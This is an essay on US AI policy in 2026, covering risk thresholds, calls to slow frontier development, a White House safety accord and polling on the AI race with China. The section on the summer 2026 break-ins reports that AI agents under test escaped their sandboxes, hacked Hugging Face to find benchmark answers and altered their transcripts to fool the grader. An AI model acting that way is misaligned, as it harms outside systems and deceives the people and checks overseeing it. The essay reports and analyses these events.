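Khlaaf and Myers West start their argument with risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which someone has to act. Engineers need a threshold to decide whether a system is safe enough. Khlaaf and Myers West trace the idea to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, a level he compared to the risks people accept in everyday life, and that designers should aim for far fewer. He thought that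 in a democracy, experts should estimate the risks and let public decision-makers choose how much to accept.

Nobody has agreed on such a threshold for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and AI safety organisations have set their own standards instead. They say these groups use a supposed arms race with China, and speculation about human extinction, to justify putting AI into weapons and critical infrastructure before it meets the requirements for other military systems. They also object to how AI developers use engineering terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case". In engineering, a safety case is a documented argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West think the AI industry has loosened these terms so much that a model can appear to meet a standard nobody has applied to it.

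They expect this to weaken the country it is supposed to protect. A general-purpose AI model has flaws that adversaries can exploit, and an army that adopts it in a hurry gives them more opportunities.

Hegseth's statement that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" is a clear example of the reasoning Khlaaf and Myers West describe, since he accepts a less reliable system because of a rival. But they do not measure how much risk the Pentagon accepted before and after officials began talking about a race, so they have not shown that the standard fell. They also treat warnings about extinction as part of the push for speed, though many people who give those warnings want development to slow down.

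The history that Khlaaf and Myers West recount suggests that rivalry need not lower standards. Starr developed his methods during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, and he thought Truman had been right to use atomic bombs against Japan. They use his example to show that an arms race does not excuse carelessness. His example also implies that the effect of security language depends on who sets the threshold and whether the public has a say.

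### What security agencies can add

Security agencies can also improve safety tests. Testing whether a model can break into a well-defended network takes people who know how to break into one themselves, and many of them work for agencies like the NSA or Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A civilian regulator would struggle to hire enough of them, particularly on CAISI's budget.

Security agencies are also used to keeping secrets. Some test results, such as a working method for making a pathogen, should never become public. Companies will not hand over an unreleased model unless they trust the government to protect it. NIST reports that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, which would be dangerous if they leaked. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified facilities, and the June order includes protections against leaks, insider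 threats and misuse of companies' intellectual property.

Security law can give a government authority it would otherwise lack. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models, but Biden was able to demand reports under the Defense Production Act.

The main disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the NSA's work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against relying on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. If the NSA raised its classified threshold so that fewer models needed review, the public couldn't tell. The agency also has a conflict of interest, because it spies on foreign networks and may want models that are good at breaking into them. Its expertise is of little use for the harms that persuaded senators to protect state laws, such as chatbots that endanger children.

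Some of these problems are smaller when a civilian body is in charge and borrows the staff and facilities it needs. CAISI worked roughly like this in May 2026. It belonged to NIST, a standards agency, brought in specialists from across the government through a task force, and could use classified facilities. A month later, Trump let the director of the NSA decide which models are capable enough to need a review, and gave NIST's parent department only a consulting role.

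## What happened when AI executives asked to slow down in September 2026?

American AI executives had often cited China when they wanted lighter rules, public money or export licences. In September 2026 several of them said AI was advancing too fast, and the head of Anthropic asked the government to help the industry slow down. President Trump refused because he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. But 17 days after the Anthropic head's request, he signed a list of safety promises with six companies.

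### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI tested an unreleased model on ExploitGym, an internal benchmark that measures how well AI can exploit flaws in software. The AI agents worked inside sandboxes meant to keep them away from outside systems. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, the agents began to communicate through a software repository that the sandboxes shared, and together they hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers exchange AI models, to look for answers to the benchmark. They then altered the transcripts of their activity to trick the program that graded them.

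OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei attributed them partly to faulty training environments that his company had failed to filter out.

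Many people inside the companies already wanted to slow down. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July, 1,134 people who work at AI labs wrote to the government, urging it to develop ways to control how fast AI advances. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist said no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed. Two researchers who had left Anthropic also spoke out that week. One of them, Joe Benton, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence", because less conscientious people would take the place of any company that stopped.

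### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. He wrote that this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, including at Anthropic. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same flaws could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

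Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders would confirm they had. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

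His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once. The evaluators would get desks, badges and laptops, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. The company could remove sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.
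2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competitors who make such agreements may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked the US government for a waiver. He thought regulation would work better than voluntary agreements, since it would also bind unwilling companies, but he expected it to take time.
3. The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complied.

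Infobae points out that Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own, and that this step lets others check the company's work but does not slow it down.

### Slowing down and staying ahead

In January 2026 Amodei thought it was impossible to slow down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. By September he wanted to slow down anyway, but still wanted to beat China. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes his aim to "keep democracies’ AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", which would give democracies room to be careful. He asked Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and to act against smuggling, distillation and the remote use of data centres abroad.

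Amodei also wanted to negotiate with China. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause, which he considered unlikely. The third level was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compared it to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes.

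The newspaper also thinks Amodei's two aims conflict, and it uses a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to explain why. In the model, two competitors each choose to race or pause. Their choice depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, how bad losing control would be and how sure they are that there is a prize. In an outcome called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. Amodei expects China to behave like this follower, so he wants to withhold chips. In the model, though, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. That suggests giving Beijing evidence about dangerous incidents, but Amodei wrote three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing such data.

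The length of the slowdown Amodei wanted helps explain his position. He hoped to gain a year or two, while Asia Society estimates that the best Chinese models are only two or three months behind. If American companies alone slowed down by a year, Chinese companies would probably overtake them unless something slowed the Chinese companies too, as a chip shortage might. But that shortage also gives Beijing a reason to distrust the proposal. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down.

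### Support from competitors

The same day, Altman said, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and he promised that OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also indicated that he agreed.

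These men run companies that build most of America's best models, so Trump could not easily say that only outsiders wanted a slowdown. But their support had so far committed them to little. Altman made the firmest new promise, which concerned evaluators rather than speed. Gan found that one careful lab lowers the risk less than a common rule does, which helps explain why Amodei wanted the government involved.

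Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the West can slow AI development and keep its lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and China is too far behind. Given Asia Society's estimate, that argument is easier to defend for computing power than for models.

### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

On 13 September, reporters at Trump's resort in Ireland asked him about the slowdown. He said that America was leading China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that whoever wins AI wins. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but complained of "negative forces" that were "bringing up things that won't happen".

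The next day, Trump and Huang had a live five-minute phone call while Huang was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles. "It's a hoax," Trump told him, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). "The robots are not going to be taking over the world." Huang also considers the risks overblown, and a slowdown could reduce demand for his chips. On social media, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He wrote that the only safeguard the nation needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

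Trump argued separately that the danger was a hoax and that slowing down would risk falling behind China. If the first argument were right, there would be no reason to slow down, whatever China did. By denying the danger, he avoided having to weigh it against the danger of falling behind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further than Trump on the danger of falling behind, saying that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". His statement corresponds to an enmity close to 1 in the 2013 model.

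Altman answered Trump with an appeal to prestige, writing, "But you could win the Nobel Peace Prize, tho." A president who mainly wants admiration might get it from a historic agreement as well as from a victory.

### Sacks's charge of self-interest

Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer ones. He told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else’s permission" to slow down. He also doubted their motives were purely altruistic, since a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous compensation claims.

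Sacks was right that no law stopped Anthropic from slowing down alone. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors, and an agreement between companies to slow down could break antitrust law. His point about compensation partly supports Amodei, because a company would not fear compensation claims unless it thought an attack was possible.

*The American Conservative* develops the charge of regulatory capture, arguing that heavy rules would burden small companies most and create a cartel. It also questions whether the evaluators are independent. METR, the research organisation that Amodei gave as an example, takes no money from AI companies but gets some of its funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of Open Philanthropy now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president. Anthropic has since hired the consulting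 firm Accenture as an evaluator, paying it $1 billion over five years.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei for similar reasons but wants a different remedy. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change what companies do. But he notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public, and he objects to giving Amodei so much power over the outcome. If all the companies slow down together, the leader stays ahead. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but it doesn't affect whether AI agents could take over the internet.

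### Beijing's reply

Chinese officials and state media paid most attention to what Amodei wrote about chips. The state-backed newspaper *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. The newspaper said his true aim was to "curb China’s AI development through technological barriers" and to exclude the country from global AI governance. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry also criticised the essay.

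Trump had dismissed the danger, but the *Global Times* editorial argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI. This left some room for an agreement, and the two governments were already planning to discuss frontier AI safety that month. But Amodei had asked China to trust a slowdown designed to keep it behind. This is a security dilemma, because America's leaders would see the export controls as protection during the slowdown, while China's leaders would see them as an attack.

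### The accord, clause by clause

On 29 September Trump invited nearly two dozen technology leaders to lunch at the White House. He and six of them signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Amodei, Huang, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

The accord begins with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. It then lists four "layers of controls and audits", which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length.

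| Layer | What each company promised | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, especially for cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and to stop them from hacking into systems | How to test the models, and which results should stop a release |
| Internal team | To give a team the power to check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | How large or independent the team must be |
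| Outside auditor | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Who qualifies as an auditor |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the controls, receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed | Whether anyone outside the company sees the reports |

In the remaining clauses, the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time".

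The promise to stop models from hacking is a response to the summer's break-ins. The third layer resembles Amodei's first step but is less demanding, because an auditor can assess a company's controls without working there every day. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and be judged by a different standard from its competitors.

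Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explains that the accord has no legal force. It also sets no penalties. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that breaks a public promise might still face legal trouble. More importantly for Amodei's proposal, the accord does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI.

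Nadella attended the lunch but did not sign, even though he had supported a slowdown and Microsoft trains its own models. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, did not sign either.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks, who did not sign it, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

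### A new name for AI

Hours after the lunch, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". He had proposed the change a week earlier at the United Nations, where he argued that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The legal definition stayed the same, but Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new one for Congress.

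Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full order. Trump praises American scientists for founding the field of AI and American companies for advancing it, but he names no rival or threat, so the order appeals much more clearly to national prestige than to security. In the newspaper's view, he wanted to improve AI's poor public image. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

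The new name may also confuse discussions of safety, because the government now uses nearly the same word for ordinary chatbots as researchers use for AI that far surpasses humans. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* warns of practical difficulties if federal documents use different terms from state laws and international standards.

### The lawsuit and the leaked bill

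Six days after Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers considered the company leaders' public support for a slowdown an illegal agreement among competitors. The suit is only an accusation, but it shows that Amodei had some reason to want legal protection. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

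Anthropic had also been circulating a confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web, safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

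The draft seemed to support Anthropic's critics in part, because the company had asked for strict outside scrutiny but was proposing fairly weak powers for the government. It fit the charge of regulatory capture less well, because rules that burden newcomers would normally include demanding licences, and Anthropic had left those out.

### What companies and the White House did next

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He wanted the United States to seek safety agreements with China and keep its export controls. He still rejected a complete stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

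This time Anthropic also slowed down a little on its own. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. These steps partly answer Infobae's criticism, but the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

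The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate". Anthropic says it must compete at the frontier to encourage others to be responsible, but thezvi thinks it also encourages them to build superintelligence faster.

The White House also followed up on the accord. On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. By December his administration had an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and on 3 December it announced the first deadlines. Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but they don't limit the pace of development.

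### Why Trump refused a slowdown but signed an accord

Trump's main stated reason for refusing was the race with China, and his administration's later decisions fit that reason. The administration accepted safety measures that don't limit how fast companies develop AI. In November the Commerce Department also issued its rule against Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips, which would hold China back. Amodei had called for action on this two months earlier, but officials may have been planning the rule anyway.

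But Trump also called the danger a hoax, and his administration had restricted AI models that it considered dangerous. In June, despite the race, it used export control law to ban two of America's most advanced models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The race framing was therefore probably enough to defeat a slowdown partly because Trump did not believe in the danger that would have justified one.

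The stock market gave Trump another reason to refuse. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that might exceed $2 trillion, OpenAI was seeking private money at about $1.4 trillion, and Trump believes light regulation helps the economy. Investors do not seem to have minded a small slowdown, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on the day it announced its waiting period. A limit lasting a year or two might have worried them much more.

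The midterm elections help explain why Trump signed an accord at all. He called the warnings a hoax on 14 September and signed the accord 15 days later, five weeks before the vote. China was no less of a rival by then, but polls showed that voters wanted guardrails, and members of Congress were under growing pressure to act. The accord let Trump respond without waiting for Congress. The elections explain its timing better than its weakness, since voters who wanted stricter guardrails would presumably have accepted binding ones. Its weakness more likely reflects Trump's general preference for light regulation and the companies' own interests.

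Distrust of the executives probably mattered less. Trump's administration was still in court with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, and many of his supporters disliked Amodei. But Trump rejected the slowdown even though Altman and Musk supported it, and then signed an accord with Amodei. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Someone who distrusted these executives would have wanted the government to check their work, but the accord relies on the companies to police themselves.

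## Does the language of a race persuade the public?

Leaders who describe AI as a race often imply that the public wants to win it. Most Americans do want their country to lead in AI, but most also want safety rules and would keep them even if development slowed. There is much less evidence on whether talk of a race changes anyone's mind. In the most direct test, a 2018 experiment, a message about staying ahead of China had little effect.

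### Three messages and a control group

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published the experiment in 2019 through GovAI, a research centre then at the University of Oxford. The polling company YouGov supplied a sample of 2,000 American adults. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick out a convenient result.

All the respondents read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. A quarter of them, the control group, read nothing more. The others each read one of three further texts, which GovAI's *Appendix B* prints in full:

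- The nationalist text reported calls for much more investment to keep America ahead. It quoted a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The text on the risk of war warned that both countries might deploy military AI they could not control. It quoted Elon Musk, who called competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The "common humanity" text gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared AI's dangers but thought researchers could create it "for the good of the world".

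Respondents then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

| Extra text | More military AI: agree / disagree | Cooperate with China: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
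| None (control group) | 49% / 14% | 49% / 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% / 17% | 46% / 19% |
| Risk of war | 46% / 20% | 50% / 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% / 13% | 51% / 15% |

Only the text on the risk of war clearly changed opinion, and only about military AI. Among those who read it, the share who agreed with more military investment was three percentage points lower than in the control group, and the share who disagreed was six points higher. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* says the text lowered agreement "by 27%", which appears to be the relative fall in the average score, not a fall of 27 percentage points. Zhang and Dafoe scored answers from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement, and the average works out at about 0.613 in the control group and 0.446 among those who read about war.

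Even this small effect is uncertain. The common humanity text contained the same warning about uncontrollable weapons, yet it changed almost nothing. Zhang and Dafoe also tested three messages on two questions, which makes six comparisons. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one would pass the usual test of significance.

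The nationalist text did not raise support for military AI. But this is weak evidence that race language fails to persuade, because the control group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment could not measure the effect of hearing about one. It also tested only a few sentences, whereas voters have heard about a race with China for years.

Few newer experiments vary whether people read about a race or about China. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025), a University of Maryland survey, comes fairly close, because it showed 1,202 adults arguments for and against several policies. One was a treaty banning weapons that fire without a human decision. The case against it included the argument that countries that refused to sign would gain an advantage, and 60 percent found this case convincing. But 81 percent found the first argument for the treaty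 convincing, and more than twice as many called that argument "very convincing" as said the same of the case against.

The case against the treaty included rivalry, but also the claims that AI weapons would be more accurate and keep soldiers safer. The survey had no control group, so it can't show that any argument changed people's minds. In another part of the survey, 79 percent of respondents favoured testing AI before companies or agencies use it for decisions such as loans and hiring. They had first read five arguments against such tests, none of which mentioned China.

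### 72 percent or 43 percent?

Surveys of what Americans already think are more common, but they can seem to contradict each other. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) gives "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public shares the White House's view of AI as a contest America must win. In its spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher out of 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that only 43 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 called American leadership extremely or very important.

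The wording of the two surveys can explain most of the gap, though support may also have fallen in the 15 months between them. RAND used a scale from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"), and its 72 percent includes everyone above the midpoint. Pew offered five answers in words, and its 43 percent excludes the 34 percent who chose the middle one, "somewhat important" (Pew Research Center, *Topline questionnaire*, 2026). Many people who would give RAND a 6 or 7 might choose that answer in Pew's survey.

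RAND's full results allow a fairer comparison, but its table labels the 11 points of the scale from 1 to 11, so each score looks one point too high.

| | RAND, spring 2025 | Pew, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support for US leadership | 44% (9 or 10 out of 10) | 43% (extremely or very important) |
| At least moderate support | 72% (6 or higher) | 77% (at least somewhat important) |

It is unclear which score on RAND's scale corresponds to "very important", so the close match between the surveys may be partly luck. RAND's question also covered leading in the use of AI, not just its development. Still, the two surveys are consistent with public opinion having hardly changed. Most Americans think leading matters, and a little under half feel strongly about it.

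Neither organisation was working for a client with a stake in the answer. RAND paid for its research from its own income and philanthropic gifts, and Pew, a nonprofit research centre, used its own panel.

Pew also asked which country was more advanced in developing AI, and 36 percent of respondents said China, 12 percent said the United States, 18 percent said they were about equal, and 33 percent were unsure. Many Americans therefore believe that their country is behind, although it leads in models and computing power. This impression goes back to at least 2018, when 53 percent of those asked about China in Zhang and Dafoe's survey rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, compared with 46 percent of those asked about the United States. People elsewhere share it. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a poll of more than 18,000 people by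 the London consultancy Public First, in which majorities in 11 of 15 countries thought China was ahead.

In Pew's results, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43 percent to 30), but less likely to consider American leadership extremely or very important (34 percent to 54). Women and men differed in the same way. These results give little support to the idea that alarming people about China's progress makes them want a race, though they are averages for large groups and the pattern could be different among individuals.

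RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but were no more or less worried about China taking the lead. It concluded that this worry comes from broader attitudes to China. If so, leaders who warn of a Chinese victory are mostly drawing on existing distrust.

### When people have to choose

People can tell a pollster that AI leadership is important without giving anything up. Questions that force a trade-off are more useful for judging policy, and in several of them most people chose safety.

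Gallup polled Americans on whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80 percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to continue the work of his commission on AI, so it is unlikely to want America to fall behind.

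Gallup's question did not mention China, so people may not have been thinking about a rival. Change Research, another polling company, named China in a survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, though by a smaller margin than Democrats did. This question matches the politicians' argument most closely, but Swartz does not give the percentages, so the majority could be narrow. Swartz works for Change Research and mentions no outside client.

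*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) tested similar preferences in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In December 2025, 14,239 people chose between pairs of imaginary regulations. Some regulations aimed to protect people from harm by AI and others to strengthen innovation. They also differed in whether governments or companies wrote them and whether they were national or international.

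In an experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, who work at Swedish universities, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. That figure includes many pairs in which both regulations had the same aim, and it implies that about six in ten chose safety when the aims differed. The preference for safety in the United States was among the strongest. It was weakest in India and China, and the Chinese result was not statistically significant. The experiment did not mention a race. The overall preference for safety was smaller than Gallup found, perhaps because innovation sounds more attractive than "reducing rules".

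Other polls come from groups that want stricter rules on AI, such as the AI Policy Institute, an American nonprofit. In its June 2024 poll, reported by TIME, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few voters would oppose, so the answers may reflect fear of America's enemies as much as support for regulation.

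The institute's newer poll, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), surveyed 1,007 likely voters.

| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% for standards |
| Required reviews or voluntary ones | 65% to 22% for required reviews |
| Government-led standards or company-led ones | 62% to 24% for government-led standards |

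Here too, the wording favoured the sponsor's side, because the option of no regulation left all responsibility with users. The alternatives offered also strongly affected the answers. When voters chose between banning a local data centre and building it without any AI rules, 57 percent chose the ban, but only 38 percent did when the data centre came with safeguards. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight wordings, so it is much clearer that voters support oversight than how many do.

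Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports on a March 2026 poll in which safeguards and copyright protection were more popular than being ahead of China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists' organisations whose members fear losing work to AI, paid for the poll. Because the poll compared the popularity of separate goals, it does not show which one people would give up for the other.

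### Wanting both

Many people want both American leadership in AI and safety rules. In the Gallup survey, 79 percent thought it important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 percent wanted to keep safety rules even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Since the two shares add up to 159 percent, at least 59 percent of respondents gave both answers.

RAND's survey leads to a similar conclusion. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports further results from the same 2,000 adults, 78 percent of whom rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher out of 10. At least about half must therefore have rated both monitoring and American leadership that highly. The same researchers wrote RAND's 2025 publication, which described the public and the White House as "in sync" but did not include the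 result on monitoring.

Wanting America to lead in AI and wanting safety rules conflict only if the rules would make America lose its lead. Many voters may doubt that they would, or may want America to lead partly so that their own government can set the rules. Voters who accept that there is a trade-off mostly choose safety, at least in polls. They might choose differently if they faced higher prices or a visible Chinese success, and polls can't reproduce those conditions well.

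Americans agree much less about what part other countries should play in governing AI. In a Fox News poll (2026), 51 percent of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on regulating AI, and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans opposed it. When Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to manage very capable AI, the most common single answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who named someone chose a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business. People who worried more about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the US government or private companies.

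In securitization theory, a leader's claim succeeds only if an audience accepts it. Gallup found that 85 percent of Americans believe a global competition for the most advanced AI is already under way. Most Americans therefore accept that there is a contest, whether or not leaders' speeches persuaded them. They have not accepted that winning it requires fewer rules. But the public may not be the most important audience. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, advanced education and managerial or professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety than others did, and most politicians and executives belong to that group.

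Anyone in the dispute over slowing AI development can therefore cite a real poll. Trump can say that most Americans want their country to lead, but not that they want to remove safety rules to do so. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16 percent of voters, and only 20 percent of Republicans, wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Amodei can say that most Americans would accept slower development in return for safety rules. He has less evidence that they want an agreement with China. Campaigners for a complete halt have even less evidence of public support, since two thirds of voters in the institute's poll preferred safety standards to a ban on more powerful AI.

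## Were earlier technology races based on correct beliefs about the rival?

Many Americans overestimate China's progress in AI. American leaders made larger mistakes about their rivals during the Second World War and the Cold War, and rushed to build weapons as a result. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl use the atomic bomb and the "missile gap" of the late 1950s to argue that a government should find out whether it is in a race before it rushes to build weapons. Two other cases test this lesson: the bomber gap of the mid-1950s, and the Soviet biological weapons programme, in which Moscow misjudged Washington.

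### The German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and physicists who had fled from Hitler feared that he would get an atomic bomb first. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt in August 1939. The fear peaked in mid-1942, when Arthur Compton, who led the bomb research in Chicago, wrote that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. Compton had no intelligence about the German project. He assumed that German physicists knew what he knew, and he wanted more support for his programme.

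German physicists did know much of it, but they reached a different conclusion. According to Belfield and Ruhl, Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, the month Compton wrote his warning. Armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials elsewhere. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* dates the decision to the end of 1942 at the latest. German scientists continued small-scale research while the Americans moved to industrial production. In 1944 the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product.

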